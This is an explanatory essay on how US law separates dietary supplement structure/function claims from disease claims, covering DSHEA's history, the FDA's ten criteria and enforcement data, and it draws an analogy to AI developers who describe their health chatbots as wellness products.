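# What dietary supplement claims law teaches about letting AI developers classify their own products

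## How US law sorts products by what their sellers say

In the United States, the legal category of a health product depends largely on what its seller says it is for. A capsule of herbs and vitamins may be a dietary supplement, which a company can usually sell without asking permission, or a drug, which usually needs prior approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress set the current boundary in the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA). Developers of AI systems that advise people on health, law or safety now make a comparable choice when they call a product "wellness", "information" or "assistance". Three decades of supplement regulation can inform how far regulators should rely on such descriptions.

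Suppose a company sells a capsule containing St John's wort, the amino acid 5-HTP and some B vitamins. If the company labels it "supports a healthy mood", and makes no stronger claim elsewhere, the capsule is a dietary supplement. If the company labels it "relieves depression", the capsule is an unapproved drug, and selling it across state lines breaks federal law, even though its contents, dose and any effect on the body are the same.

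In December 2020, FDA staff reviewed the website of Mountain Peak Nutritionals, an Oregon company that sold a product named Mood Support. The site discussed depression at length and compared 5-HTP with Prozac, Paxil and Zoloft. In its letter to the company, *Mountain Peak Nutritionals* (2021), the FDA said these claims showed that the company intended the product to treat a disease, which made it a drug. Because experts did not generally recognize it as safe and effective for that use, it was also a "new drug", which needs approval before sale. The FDA added that the product was misbranded, because depression requires a practitioner's supervision and nobody could write adequate directions for a layperson treating it alone. Better instructions on the bottle would therefore not have helped, and the company had to drop the claims or seek approval.

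That was one of ten letters about products marketed for depression and other mental disorders that the FDA (2021) posted the next day. The agency reminded readers that such products are drugs "even if they are labeled as dietary supplements". The trade publication Natural Products Insider complained that the FDA had quoted some phrases, such as "supporting emotional health", that would have been lawful on their own. The complaint has some merit as a point about clarity, but it also confirms the point about the two bottles, that a mild phrase is lawful until a stronger one appears beside it.

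### The statutory categories and intended use

The definitions come from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and most of them are in the U.S. Code section *Definitions; generally*. Food means articles that people or animals use for food or drink, along with chewing gum and the components of either. The part of the drug definition that applied to Mood Support covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". Another clause covers articles, other than food, that the seller intends to affect the structure or any function of the body.

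A medical device has the same two kinds of purpose as a drug but works differently. It is an instrument, machine or similar article that does not achieve its main purposes through chemical action in or on the body, or by being metabolized. Congress has excluded certain software functions from the definition.

US law defines a dietary supplement as a product other than tobacco that is intended to supplement the diet and contains a vitamin, mineral, herb, amino acid or other dietary substance, or a concentrate or extract of these (statutory text reprinted in the National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology*, 2017). The label must also identify the product as a supplement, and the seller may not present it as a conventional food or as the sole item of a meal.

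Without DSHEA, a capsule for mood could count as a drug under either label, because the seller intends it to affect a function of the body. Under the Act's narrow exemption, a truthful statement about the body's structure or function, made under the Act's conditions, does not by itself make a supplement a drug under the structure-or-function clause. The exemption does not apply to the disease clause, so the law distinguishes two kinds of claim. A structure/function claim is a statement that a product affects or maintains a normal structure or function of the body, and a supplement may carry one without approval. A disease claim is a statement, express or implied, that a product diagnoses, treats, cures, mitigates or prevents a disease, and it makes the supplement a drug.

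Nearly all of these definitions use the word "intended." A product's intended use is the use its seller means it to have, as officials infer from the seller's claims and other objective evidence. That evidence can include material that isn't on the bottle. In *Enlifta, LLC* (2021), another of the ten letters, the FDA relied partly on customer testimonials that the company had posted on its website.

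This kind of boundary is a claims-based line, which depends on what the seller says about the product. A function-based line depends on what the product does. US law uses both. Whether a product is a drug or a device depends mostly on how it works, and some limits on supplements depend on what they contain. The FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002) explained that an ingredient the agency approved as a drug before anyone marketed it as a supplement can be barred from supplements, whatever the label claims. So the seller's words decide the category only for products whose ingredients are allowed in supplements.

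### What the FDA and the FTC each police

Two federal agencies oversee what sellers say about their products. The FDA has primary responsibility for labeling, which covers the container label and any written or graphic matter that accompanies the product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has primary responsibility for advertising. These roles overlap. FTC staff explained in industry guidance that the agencies' agreement does not stop the FTC from acting on a deceptive label, and the Mountain Peak letter was based on web pages that an ordinary reader would call advertising.

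The two agencies also judge claims differently. The FDA uses the kind of claim to determine the product's category, which in turn determines whether the seller needed approval. The FTC asks what reasonable consumers would take the whole advertisement to mean, and whether the advertiser had adequate evidence for that meaning, known as substantiation, before running it. The FTC draws no sharp distinctions between categories of health product, and DSHEA's provisions on structure/function claims do not govern how it judges an advertisement.

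In one of the FTC staff's examples, an advertisement for an herbal supplement called "Cold Away" promises immune support for a healthy nose and throat in winter, next to pictures of people sneezing. It never says that the product prevents colds, but consumers would probably understand it that way, so the advertiser needs evidence that the product prevents colds. Choosing verbs carefully therefore does little to help a seller under this approach. However, the FTC does not approve such claims in advance either, and it brings cases after the advertisement has run. Between 1998 and the new guidance, it settled or adjudicated more than 200 cases over health-related products, including foods, over-the-counter drugs, equipment, apps and supplements.

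### Why Congress passed DSHEA

The dispute behind DSHEA grew out of the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990. That act required the FDA to write rules for claims on food, which would also cover supplements because the law then classed them as food (Porter, 1993, *Dietary Supplements*, Congressional Research Service). The rules covered health claims, which are FDA-reviewed statements that a food substance reduces the risk of a disease. The FDA was to allow a health claim only where there was "significant scientific agreement". In December 1991 it proposed to allow only one for supplements, on calcium and osteoporosis.

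Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, who sponsored the supplement bill with Senator Tom Harkin, criticized the FDA on the Senate floor in August 1994. His speech, printed in the Congressional Record under *To Amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1994), lists many grievances. The FDA had tried to classify high-dose vitamins as over-the-counter drugs, until Congress stopped it in 1976. It had also argued that black currant oil became a food additive when a manufacturer put it in a gelatin capsule, a theory that two federal appeals courts rejected in 1993.

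Hatch's best example was folic acid. In September 1992 the Public Health Service recommended that all women of childbearing age get enough of it to prevent birth defects. The FDA did not propose to allow the corresponding health claim until October 1993, and in the meantime a manufacturer broke the law if it repeated the government's advice to its customers. Hatch was an advocate and much of the speech is invective, but he was right that prior review had kept accurate and useful information from buyers.

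The bill had broad support. Sixty-six senators cosponsored it, and Hatch thanked trade associations, supplement manufacturers, the consumer group Citizens for Health, and AIDS activists in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *The Potent Politics of Vitamins* (1994) described the campaign by the industry, which then sold $4 billion of products a year. Celebrities joined the campaign and sent Washington a videotape that showed the actor Mel Gibson being hauled from his home in handcuffs over vitamins, according to Time's *Mad About Vitamins*.

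Senator Edward Kennedy was the main advocate of caution in the Senate debate. He thought the definition of a supplement was broad enough to include products that other countries treated as prescription drugs, and he wanted a safety standard that would let the FDA remove dangerous products quickly. The New York Times had called an earlier version "The 1993 Snake Oil Protection Act", as a later column in Time recalled. In the House, Representatives Henry Waxman and John Dingell held the bill back until the approaching election meant that blocking it would hurt their party, according to the trade publication New Hope (2008). President Clinton signed the bill on October 25, 1994.

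The claims-based line came partly from a bargain in those last months. Hatch had wanted supplements to carry health claims without the FDA's approval. In the Congressional Record he explained that he and Harkin would consider a claims process if shoppers could see independent literature about supplements and manufacturers could make structure/function statements such as "calcium builds strong bones". He maintained that manufacturers already had the right to make such statements and that the bill merely clarified it. Either way, the bargain settled which claims the FDA would review in advance, and it did not depend on whether shoppers notice a difference between the two kinds of claim.

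### What each category costs before the first sale

The settlement left supplement sellers with far less to do than drug sellers. According to the FDA's guide for small firms, a supplement seller that wants to make a structure/function claim must have substantiation before making it, notify the agency within 30 days after first marketing the product, and print a disclaimer. The disclaimer, as given in the FDA's *Structure/Function Claims*, tells buyers that the agency has not evaluated the claim and that the seller does not intend the product for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. None of these duties requires FDA review before the product goes on sale. The main exception is for a dietary ingredient new to the market since October 1994, for which the seller may have to send the FDA evidence of safety 75 days before marketing.

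A company that wants to write "relieves depression" must first give the FDA scientific data showing that the product is safe and effective for that use. In practice this means clinical trials, and the FDA may refuse.

| Category and claim | What the seller owes | FDA's role before the first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional food, structure/function claim | A truthful claim; no notice or disclaimer | None |
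| Dietary supplement, structure/function claim | Substantiation, a disclaimer, and notice within 30 days of marketing | None, unless an ingredient is new |
| Food or supplement, health claim | Evidence linking the substance to a lower risk of disease | Reviews the claim |
| New drug, disease claim | Data showing safety and effectiveness for the stated use | Approves or refuses the product |
| Medical device | From simple registration to clinical evidence, depending on risk | Varies with the risk |

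A seller who can reach roughly the same customers with a weaker claim, such as "supports a healthy mood", avoids drug trials, the wait for approval and the risk of refusal. The seller gains most when the evidence is weak, because a product that would fail a drug trial can still be sold as a supplement. The substantiation duty should in principle catch such products, but the seller is the first to judge its own evidence.

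The market has grown greatly under these terms. The findings in the 1994 Senate bill put the number of products at about 4,000. *Dietary supplements*, an article from the American Medical Association, put it at between 50,000 and 80,000 by 2022 and added that the FDA was unaware of many of them. *Happy Birthday DSHEA* (2019), an anniversary statement from the herbal industry association AHPA, reports that annual sales rose from roughly $4 billion in 1994 to more than $45 billion in 2019. It credits the law with widening consumers' choice, and low entry costs surely did that. The totals don't show how much of the growth came from the law rather than from rising prices or a growing taste for supplements, or how many of the products work.

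### Self-classification

A supplement company in effect chooses its product's legal category when it writes the label, and nobody reviews the choice beforehand. If the FDA disagrees, it usually starts with a public warning letter, like the one to Mountain Peak, in which the agency tells the firm that it appears to be breaking the law and asks for a correction. The letter itself imposes no penalty. In technology, the same arrangement is called self-classification, meaning that a developer decides, without prior review, which legal category its product belongs to.

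Software sellers have adopted the supplement industry's tactics, including disclaimers. FTC staff guidance describes a smartphone app that flashes light at the skin and promises relief from acne, with a notice directly below the promise that the app is "for entertainment purposes only". The staff consider the notice ineffective because it contradicts the claim. An app that made no claim about acne would be a harder case.

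Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a large language model and lists it in an app store as a "wellness companion" for stress and sleep. That description makes it resemble a general wellness product, the FDA's term for a low-risk product meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle, which the agency does not regulate as a medical device. If the listing said "treats depression" instead, the same software would be intended to treat a disease and would meet the definition of a device. The company chooses the description, but a user who types that she cannot get out of bed gets the same reply under either one.

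## Structure/function claims and disease claims

Officials have specified in unusual detail which descriptions put a dietary supplement in which category. DSHEA added a single paragraph on this to the food and drug law, 21 U.S.C. 343(r)(6), and the FDA turned it into a working test in a regulation, 21 CFR 101.93. The agency proposed the rule in 1998 and changed its mind about many phrases before issuing the final version in 2000.

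### The statements a supplement may carry

The statute permits four kinds of statement. A seller may describe how a nutrient or other dietary ingredient affects the body's structure or function, as in "calcium builds strong bones". It may describe the documented mechanism by which the ingredient maintains that structure or function. It may say the product contributes to general well-being. It may also claim a benefit for a classical nutrient deficiency disease, such as scurvy, if it discloses how common the disease is in the United States. The permission does not cover claims about other diseases.

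Paragraph (f) of the regulation restates the permission for structure/function claims. Paragraph (g) defines disease and sets ten criteria, any one of which makes a statement a disease claim. The two kinds of claim overlap because diseases are abnormalities of the body's structure or function. A seller could therefore describe almost any treatment by its effect on the body without mentioning the disease, as the FDA acknowledged in its final rule, *Regulations on Statements Made for Dietary Supplements* (2000). Because of this overlap, the agency identified disease claims first and treated the rest as potentially lawful.

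### Two definitions of disease

FDA's 1998 proposal, *Regulations on Statements Made for Dietary Supplements*, defined disease as any departure from the normal structure or function of a body part, organ or system, shown by characteristic signs or symptoms. Laboratory measurements counted as signs, so raised cholesterol or blood sugar would qualify.

This wording would have replaced the FDA's narrower 1993 definition, written for health claims. That definition describes a disease as "damage to an organ, part, structure, or system of the body" that stops it working properly, or a state of health that leads to such a failure (the FDA's example is hypertension). It excludes deficiency diseases. The FDA worried that the word "damage" would also exclude headaches and most mental illnesses, which usually leave no visible injury. Health professionals shared this concern and said the word could exclude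 early diabetes too.

The proposal drew more than 235,000 submissions. Many were form letters, and almost all those from industry and individuals objected to some part of it. Critics of the new definition thought it would cover trivial departures from normal, and one commenter said it would make gray hair a disease. The practical effect looked small relative to the protest. By then the FDA had objected to about 150 of some 2,300 notices from supplement sellers, and it estimated that the proposed criteria would have added only about 60 objections.

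In January 2000 the FDA went back to the 1993 definition, partly because Congress had wanted to allow more claims without drug regulation. But the FDA read that definition broadly. It reasoned that an organ or system's failure to function properly is indirect evidence of damage, so depression and migraine remained diseases. The industry got the wording it wanted, but the FDA kept most of its power to treat claims as disease claims. For example, a capsule sold to relieve depression would be a drug under either definition.

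### Aging, menopause and pregnancy

The treatment of ordinary life stages changed much more. In 1998 the FDA said that aging, menopause and pregnancy were not diseases, but that any recognizable abnormality arising from them was. It grouped hot flashes, premenstrual syndrome and declining sexual function with Alzheimer's disease and toxemia of pregnancy, a dangerous complication. Many commenters found this absurd, since most people experience some of these things at the relevant stage of life.

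Under the final rule, a condition that accompanies a natural state counts as a disease only if it is uncommon or can cause significant or permanent harm. A condition is ordinarily considered common if more than half of the people in that state have it. A supplement may therefore carry claims about hot flashes, morning sickness, wrinkles, hair loss, ordinary acne and mild memory problems in old age. Claims about osteoporosis, glaucoma, dementia, cystic acne or severe depression linked to the menstrual cycle remain disease claims.

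Some commenters wanted any condition that affects most people to count as normal on that basis alone, and gave enlarged prostate as an example. The FDA refused, because a common condition can still do lasting damage if someone treats it with a product that doesn't work. In effect, the second half of the criterion tests the risk to a buyer who relies on the product and gets no effective treatment.

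That concern is sensible, but it assumes buyers know which condition they have. Someone in the early stages of dementia could easily believe she has the mild forgetfulness the label mentions, and the label would still be lawful.

Some changes went against the industry. The FDA had listed "inhibits platelet aggregation" as acceptable in 1998, but forbade it in 2000 because stopping platelets from clumping is how several approved drugs prevent strokes and heart attacks. It made the opposite change for constipation, allowing claims about the occasional kind as long as the label did not suggest treating the chronic kind.

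### The ten criteria

The table pairs wording that the FDA treats as a disease claim with similar wording that it permits, if nothing else in the labeling changes the meaning. The examples come from the final rule and the FDA's 2002 guide for small firms.

| A statement is a disease claim if it suggests that the product… | Disease claim | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Affects a disease or class of diseases, named or described | "relieves crushing chest pain" | "helps maintain cardiovascular function" |
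| 2. Affects the characteristic signs or symptoms of a disease | "reduces joint pain" | "helps support cartilage and joint function" |
| 3. Affects an uncommon or harmful condition linked to a natural state | Severe depression linked to the menstrual cycle | Mild mood changes linked to the menstrual cycle |
| 4. Affects disease, through its name, formulation, citations, pictures or use of the word "disease" | A product named "CircuCure" | A product named "HeartTabs", sold to maintain healthy circulation |
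| 5. Belongs to a class of products for treating or preventing disease | "antidepressant" | "diuretic that relieves temporary water-weight gain" |
| 6. Is a substitute for a disease therapy | "Herbal Prozac" | A truthful comparison with a drug that is not for a disease |
| 7. Adds to the effect of a disease therapy | Helps maintain healthy blood sugar "when taking insulin" | Helps maintain healthy blood sugar |
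| 8. Has a role in the body's response to disease | "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" | "supports the immune system" |
| 9. Deals with a therapy's side effects, where these are diseases | Maintains intestinal flora in people on antibiotics | "helps maintain intestinal flora" |
| 10. Affects disease in some other way | Any wording the other nine miss | — |

The fourth criterion covers much more than the main sentence on the label. A product name is a disease claim if it contains a recognizable part of a disease's name, as "CarpalHealth" does for carpal tunnel syndrome. Even an accurate ingredient listing can be a disease claim if the FDA has regulated the ingredient mainly as a drug and consumers know it as a treatment. Aspirin is one of the agency's examples.

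A seller may usually show a picture of a healthy organ, but it may not show an electrocardiogram trace, because most consumers cannot tell a healthy trace from an unhealthy one and will think of heart disease either way. A seller may also print the general advice that "a good diet promotes good health and prevents the onset of disease". If it removes "a good diet", the remaining words describe the product and become a disease claim.

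Scientific citations were more contentious because the FDA's proposal would have made it a disease claim to cite any article whose title referred to a disease use. Companies objected that the law required them to hold evidence while the FDA was stopping them from showing it to customers. The agency gave way in part, so a seller may now list such an article in a brochure's bibliography if the article supports the stated claim and gets no special prominence. Citing the same title on the bottle or its packaging is still a disease claim.

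### Paired wordings and the reasons for them

The two cholesterol claims fall under the second criterion, which covers signs and symptoms. "Lowers cholesterol" is a disease claim however the seller qualifies it, because people lower their cholesterol to treat a raised level or prevent heart disease. Sellers may instead say that a supplement "helps to maintain cholesterol levels that are already within the normal range".

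A trade association asked what a healthy cholesterol level could be other than a lower one. The FDA answered that the body needs cholesterol for cell membranes, nerve sheaths, hormones and bile, so a normal level matters for reasons other than heart disease. The physiology is right, but it seems a poor explanation of why people buy the product, since few shoppers with normal cholesterol are probably worried about having enough for these functions.

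The FDA made a better argument in its reply to a former Surgeon General, who wanted supplements to carry cholesterol-lowering claims because heart disease kills so many people. The agency saw those deaths as a reason not to allow the claims. Proven drugs reduce deaths from heart disease, so a person with high cholesterol who takes an ineffective supplement instead has a great deal to lose. On this view, prior review is most needed for the claims buyers would rely on most heavily.

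Under the eighth criterion, which covers immunity, the FDA permits "supports the immune system" but not "supports the body's antiviral capabilities", and it described the difference as "one of specificity". White blood cells also clear away aging red blood cells, so supporting the whole immune system need not mean fighting illness, whereas an antiviral claim concerns a class of diseases. Some commenters saw no significant difference and wanted the FDA to permit both phrases, while others saw none and wanted it to forbid both. One commenter complained that "supports the immune system" was too vague to be useful.

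They had a point, because sellers benefit under the rule from saying less. But the rule does restrict some implied claims. The FDA also ruled out "promotes general well-being during the cold and flu season", which hints at illness only by naming the time of year.

The fifth criterion determines whether an appetite claim is a disease claim. The FDA declined to treat "appetite suppressant" as the name of a class of disease treatments, because obesity is a disease but being somewhat overweight is not, and the product might be for ordinary weight loss. If the label mentions obesity, the same words become a disease claim. Several medical associations objected to this reasoning when the agency applied it to "use as part of your weight loss plan". The legal category depends on how heavy the intended buyer is, but nobody checks the weight of actual buyers.

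The two blood sugar statements in the table differ by three words, "when taking insulin." Those words make the statement a disease claim under the seventh criterion because people who take insulin have diabetes. A seller who omits them can say that the product helps maintain a healthy blood sugar level, and people with diabetes may still buy it.

Naming a group of customers can imply a disease claim, just as naming a drug can. "Maintains healthy lung function" is acceptable, but the FDA decided under the second criterion that "maintains healthy lungs in smokers" implies preventing lung cancer and chronic lung disease. It treated a claim about normal bone density "in post-menopausal women" the same way because of osteoporosis. It also rejected a claim to maintain normal urine flow in men over 50. Flow usually declines in men of that age, most often because of an enlarged prostate, so a product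 that "maintained" normal flow would be improving it.

The second criterion also applies to claims about sleep and heartburn, where classification depends on how long the problem lasts. "For the relief of occasional sleeplessness" is a structure/function claim. "Helps you fall asleep if you have difficulty falling asleep" is a disease claim because it implies treating insomnia, unless the context limits it to occasional sleeplessness. Similarly, a structure/function claim may refer to occasional heartburn but not to persistent heartburn, which can be a sign of serious illness.

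The permitted phrases in this group came from a commenter's list of claims for over-the-counter drugs. The FDA evaluates the benefits and risks of those drugs, but it does not evaluate a supplement before its seller uses the same words. A drug and a supplement can therefore make the same claim with very different evidence behind it.

Even the FDA had difficulty classifying claims consistently. In one document, it ruled out "inhibits platelet aggregation" but said that a claim about ginger did not appear to be a disease claim. The claim was that ginger supports the cardiovascular system by blocking the production of two substances "associated with platelet aggregation". This wording is less direct and starts from general support for a body system, which may explain the difference, but a company's lawyer could reasonably have failed to predict it.

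### How the FDA judges implied claims

Some commenters wanted a simpler test based on verbs. Sellers would avoid "diagnose", "prevent", "treat", "cure" and "mitigate", but could freely use words such as "support", "maintain" and "promote". The FDA rejected this because a seller could write "relieves arthritis pain" without using a forbidden word. No verb by itself makes a claim allowed or forbidden. A seller may claim that a product improves memory, if nothing suggests that it treats a disease, but may not claim that it promotes low blood pressure.

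The FDA reads a supplement's label together with the rest of its labeling. One commenter asked about a supplement named "pain free" and labeled "to support and maintain joints". The statement about joints would have been lawful alone, and a supplement may also claim to treat minor pain if nothing ties the pain to a disease. Together, though, the name and the statement amount to a claim of relieving joint pain, which is characteristic of arthritis, so the FDA considered the combination a disease claim. Context can also make a name acceptable. "Soothing Sleep" might suggest a treatment for insomnia, but the name is allowed if the label makes clear that the product is for occasional sleeplessness.

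This approach rests on the intended use rule, which lets the FDA look beyond the label to the seller's advertising and other evidence. Customers' use of the product carries less weight. Courts have suggested that if the FDA relies on customer use alone, it must show that customers use the product predominantly or nearly exclusively for the purpose in question. Under that standard, a company would not become a drug seller merely because some customers take its mood supplement for depression.

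Much of the industry argued that the FDA had no authority to regulate implied disease claims. The statute says that a supplement's statements may not "claim" to treat disease, and the industry read this as covering only express claims. The industry also argued that the disclaimer Congress required was enough to address any misunderstanding.

The FDA replied that Congress was unlikely to have banned explicit claims that a product treats disease while allowing implied ones. DSHEA had left the disease clause of the drug definition unchanged, and the agency had applied that clause to implied claims for more than 50 years. The agency added that drug companies might cut back on research if supplement sellers could reach the same patients through implied claims. The FDA's reading of the statute is the stronger one, because a ban that sellers could avoid by rewording their claims would not protect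 consumers.

The FDA's position is weaker on consumers. The agency justified the rule largely by how buyers would understand a phrase, but when a commenter asked for market research, it answered that the law did not require any and that testing every possible claim would be impractical. It also dropped the proposed test of whether consumers or health professionals would recognize a symptom as belonging to a disease. Companies can now check a medical textbook to see whether a symptom is characteristic of a disease.

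That is easier to apply and gives sellers a more consistent standard. But it can allow a phrase that many shoppers take as a promise to prevent disease. The FDA acknowledged this when it wrote that some permitted claims "may imply specific disease prevention to some consumers".

### The three conditions and the limits on the FDA

A seller that makes a structure/function claim rather than a disease claim must still meet three conditions. It must have substantiation that the statement is truthful and not misleading, notify the FDA within 30 days of first marketing the supplement with the statement, and display the required disclaimer prominently and in bold type.

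The statute does not specify what kind of study is needed to substantiate a claim, and some commenters doubted that anyone could substantiate the permitted claims. They said a company could test whether cranberry extract reduces urinary infections in people prone to them, but questioned how it could test whether the extract "supports healthy urinary tract functioning". They raised the same problem about the claim that St John's wort "supports mood".

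The FDA answered that researchers can measure changes in mood that fall short of clinical depression. It conceded that some claims on the market had no clear scientific meaning, and that others might need very large studies because they concerned healthy people. It would not let sellers switch to disease claims just because those were easier to test. That follows from the statute, but as a result the law steers companies away from claims that a trial could refute and toward claims that are hard to prove or disprove.

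The notice is short. According to the FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), it must contain the company's name and address, the supplement's name, the text of the claim and the ingredient it concerns. A responsible person must sign it and certify that the information is complete and accurate and that the company has substantiation. The same form covers claims about general well-being and nutrient deficiency. The FDA receives about 3,690 notices a year and estimates that each takes 45 minutes to prepare.

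The law prescribes the exact wording of the disclaimer's two sentences, but a seller who prints them must still meet its other legal duties. One commenter suggested letting sellers market harmless products with a label admitting that nobody had proved they worked. The FDA refused, because a supplement that does not do what its seller claims is misbranded regardless of any disclaimer on the label.

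Under these conditions the FDA generally cannot require a company to show that a supplement is safe and effective before selling it. It also cannot require the company to submit its evidence for a claim before making the claim. The company certifies that the evidence exists and keeps it. In 2000 the agency said it lacked the resources to inspect the quality of that evidence in most cases.

The seller also doesn't have to wait for the FDA to answer its notice, which it can submit up to a month after the product goes on sale. Officials can then object if they think the wording is a disease claim, but their silence doesn't mean they have accepted the claim.

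### Health claims

A health claim is the main lawful way to link a supplement to a disease without drug approval. Saying that calcium "builds strong bones" is a structure/function claim, and saying that enough calcium lowers the risk of osteoporosis is a health claim. Saying that calcium tablets treat osteoporosis would make them a drug.

Anyone can petition the FDA to authorize a health claim. The petitioner must show that the substance is safe at the amount needed to justify the claim, and that there is significant scientific agreement among qualified experts that all the publicly available evidence supports it. When the FDA issued the 2000 rule, Congress had given makers of conventional food, but not supplement sellers, a second route. Food makers could notify the agency of an authoritative statement by a designated scientific body and use a claim based on it after 120 days, unless the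 FDA or a court stopped them.

Health claims can also be implied, which gave the FDA another reason to reject implied disease claims on supplements. If a company could imply a link to a disease through a structure/function claim, it would have little reason to petition for a health claim.

In practice the incentive is already weak. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists "zinc and immune function in the elderly" among the health claims that the FDA has not authorized. Yet a company with some substantiation can put "supports the immune system" on a bottle of zinc tablets and notify the FDA afterward. The broader claim gets less scrutiny, and an older customer may not notice much difference between the two.

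### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The most concrete recent change concerns where the disclaimer must appear. The regulation requires it on every label panel that carries a claim, either next to the claim or linked to it by a symbol such as an asterisk. Many companies had printed it once, in a box, and used asterisks on the other panels. In *CRN Applauds FDA Clarification on DSHEA Disclaimer After Years of Industry Advocacy* (2025), the trade association Council for Responsible Nutrition complained of a recent rise in class-action lawsuits over this practice.

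In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer*, dated December 11, 2025, FDA said that it did not intend to enforce the every-panel requirement for now and had "rarely, if ever" done so. It said that it would probably propose removing the requirement unless its review raised significant concerns. Companies must still put the disclaimer on the label and link it to each claim.

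The letter did not change the regulation's text, and the lawsuits continued. In May 2026 the association petitioned the FDA to amend the rule itself (Council for Responsible Nutrition, *CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement*, 2026). It argued that repeating the disclaimer would clutter labels without helping consumers. It also asked the FDA to confirm that the single-box reading applies retroactively and overrides conflicting private suits, which would matter more to companies already in court than saving on printing.

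*Mid-year 2026* (Sherman, 2026) described a shift toward active federal oversight in the first half of the year, although many in the industry had expected a golden age. Sherman thought that FDA initiatives, state laws, proposals in Congress and litigation were together making companies reassess their risks, though she found no single event that had fundamentally changed the rules.

In November 2026 the FDA proposed to let companies sell N-acetylcysteine, or NAC, as a dietary supplement. NAC's status had been uncertain for years because the law can bar an ingredient from supplements if the agency approved it as a drug first. Stern (2026), in *FDA proposes NAC supplement rule amid drug preclusion debate*, reported that this was the first time the FDA had used its power to make an exception by regulation. NAC sellers could not have settled the question by rewording their claims, because it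 concerned the ingredient's history.

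## What enforcement against supplement sellers has achieved

The wording rules work only if sellers follow them and buyers understand the phrases they allow. Some sellers illegally put disease claims on supplements. Officials can make them stop once they notice, and have had many small successes, mostly by sending letters. Other sellers make only lawful structure/function claims, but their customers still expect the product to treat or prevent a disease. Officials have done much less about this misunderstanding, because these sellers have usually obeyed the wording rules.

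### From courtesy letters to injunctions

FDA staff often first see a claim in the seller's notice to the agency. If they object to it, they usually send the firm a "courtesy letter". In May 2018, for example, they wrote to Pronaphyt, which claimed that its product could be used "as an anti-inflammatory to help relieve joint pain", according to AgencyIQ's *Courtesy Letters*. A firm does not have to answer. If it does and the FDA still objects, the agency may send a second letter, according to the FDA's *Notifications for Structure/Function and Related Claims in Dietary Supplement Labeling*.

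At least one company used this procedure to get free advice. Enzymatic Therapy, a supplement maker in Wisconsin, submitted 1,044 structure/function claims in a year and received about 18 courtesy letters, according to The Tan Sheet's *Enzymatic Therapy strategy* (2002). The company said it had "no serious intention of using" some of the claims and submitted them to learn how the FDA interpreted the law. This was sensible, but the company learned only which wording the FDA would accept.

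The FDA's stronger measures begin with the untitled letter, for less serious violations, and the warning letter. After that, it can go to court to seize products or obtain an injunction. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted how often the FDA used each measure against supplement firms over ten years. The table gives the figures from *Memory Supplements* (2017).

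| FDA action | Effect | Number, fiscal years 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Untitled letter | Asks the firm to correct a less serious violation | 77 |
| Warning letter | Tells the firm it appears to break the law and asks for correction | 443 |
| Mandatory recall | Forces the firm to recall a dangerous product | 1 |
| Seizure | Removes goods from the market by court order | 9 |
| Injunction | Orders the firm to stop, with a court's backing | 21 |

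Letters made up 94% of the 551 actions. The figures cover every kind of violation, including poor manufacturing, so fewer actions concerned claims, and GAO did not report that number separately. Even the full total is only about 55 actions a year. By 2016 the FDA estimated that 80,000 supplements were on the market, and its supplement office had 26 staff and an annual budget of $5 million. Some letters cover several products, but a typical seller could still expect to go years without hearing from the agency.

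FDA officials told GAO that they put immediate safety problems first. That seems reasonable with so few staff, since a capsule containing a hidden drug can injure someone quickly. But it leaves little time for harmless products that don't work, and FDA won't learn about those products from injury reports. Officials also told GAO, in an earlier review, that most injury reports lead to no action because they contain too little information to show that the supplement caused the problem.

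The FTC took 78 actions against supplement sellers in the same ten years, 65 of them in court. About 60% of the 78 concerned weight loss. The FTC brings fewer cases than the FDA sends letters, but unlike the FDA it can compel a firm to hand over its evidence. Officials from the two agencies told GAO that they sometimes agree to let the FTC pursue a case for this reason.

### The Inspector General's 2012 study

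*Dietary Supplements: Structure/Function Claims Fail To Meet Federal Requirements* (2012) is the most detailed official study of how supplement sellers comply with these rules. Staff of the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, bought 127 supplements marketed for weight loss or immune support. They chose these two types after consulting the FDA.

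They bought 67 of the products in pharmacies, supermarkets and supplement shops in New York, Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle. They found the other 60 by searching for related terms on three search engines, and tried to include as many brands as possible. They did not look for products that seemed to break the rules. Every product had at least one structure/function claim, and the median was three, for a total of 378 claims.

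The staff found prohibited disease claims on 26 of the 127 products, or 20%. (An appendix gives 17 immune products and 11 weight-loss products, a total of 28.) The examples they printed were clear violations. One seller offered "a cure for every ailment", and another wrote "Contains natural cancer fighters, boosts immune system, helps prevent colds, flu". The FDA's fine distinctions about platelets or occasional heartburn could hardly have confused these sellers. They either didn't know the basic rule or didn't expect anyone to enforce it.

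Nine of the 127 products, or 7%, lacked the disclaimer. FDA staff could find notices for only 21, but some sellers may have sent notices that the agency lost track of. It stored scanned notices in a form that nobody could search by keyword, filed paper copies by date, and had a scanning backlog of almost a year.

Of the 21 notices, 17 lacked some required information. Eleven contained claims that didn't match the product's label, so a regulator would have had to buy the product to know what the seller had claimed. Only 12 included the company's statement that it had substantiation.

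#### The evidence companies sent

The Inspector General's staff also asked for the evidence behind the claims on 119 of the products, leaving out eight whose makers were abroad or unreachable. Replying was voluntary, and 66 of the 104 manufacturers sent 1,624 documents covering 72 products. More than half of the documents were background material such as animal studies, laboratory experiments and review articles. Another 10% did not count as substantiation under the FDA's guidance, and one company sent a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper.

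The remaining 557 documents were human studies. The staff compared them with four things that the FDA's guidance asks a seller to consider:

- **Relationship to the claim:** only 2% of the studies tested the product itself. One company supported a claim about green tea extract with a study of people who drank brewed green tea.
- **Totality of the evidence:** 96% of the studies favored the claims, although staff at the National Institutes of Health said that a large body of research contradicted existing structure/function claims.
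- **Quality:** 85% were not randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials with parallel groups, and 49% studied people unlike the product's likely buyers.
- **Meaning of the claim:** 34% concerned a disease, which a structure/function claim may not mention.

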